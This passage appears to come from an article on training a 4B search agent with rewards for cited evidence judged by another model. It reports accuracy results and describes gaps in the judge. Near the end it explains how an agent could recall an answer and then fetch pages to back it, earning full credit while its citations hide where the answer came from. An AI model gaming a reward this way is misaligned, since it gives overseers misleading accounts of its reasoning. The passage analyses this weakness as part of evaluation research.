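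When the researchers gave the 4B model credit for evidence even if its answer was wrong, its average accuracy at the longer limit dropped from 36.6% to 27.1%, lower than with outcome-only training. LongRLVR worked best with a small amount of such credit, but it had a list of the necessary passages to check against. In the 4B model's training, the checks start from whatever answer the agent gives, so a wrong answer can have several supported facts connected to it.

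The judge appears fairly reliable. In a manual review of 10 attempts, it judged 95.1% of the 164 facts correctly. But it reads all the cited pages together, so a fact can pass even when the sentence that states it cites the wrong page. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the pages influenced the answer. An agent that remembered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission" and then searched for pages to confirm every clue would get full credit. A reader could use its citations to check every step, but not to find out where the answer came from.
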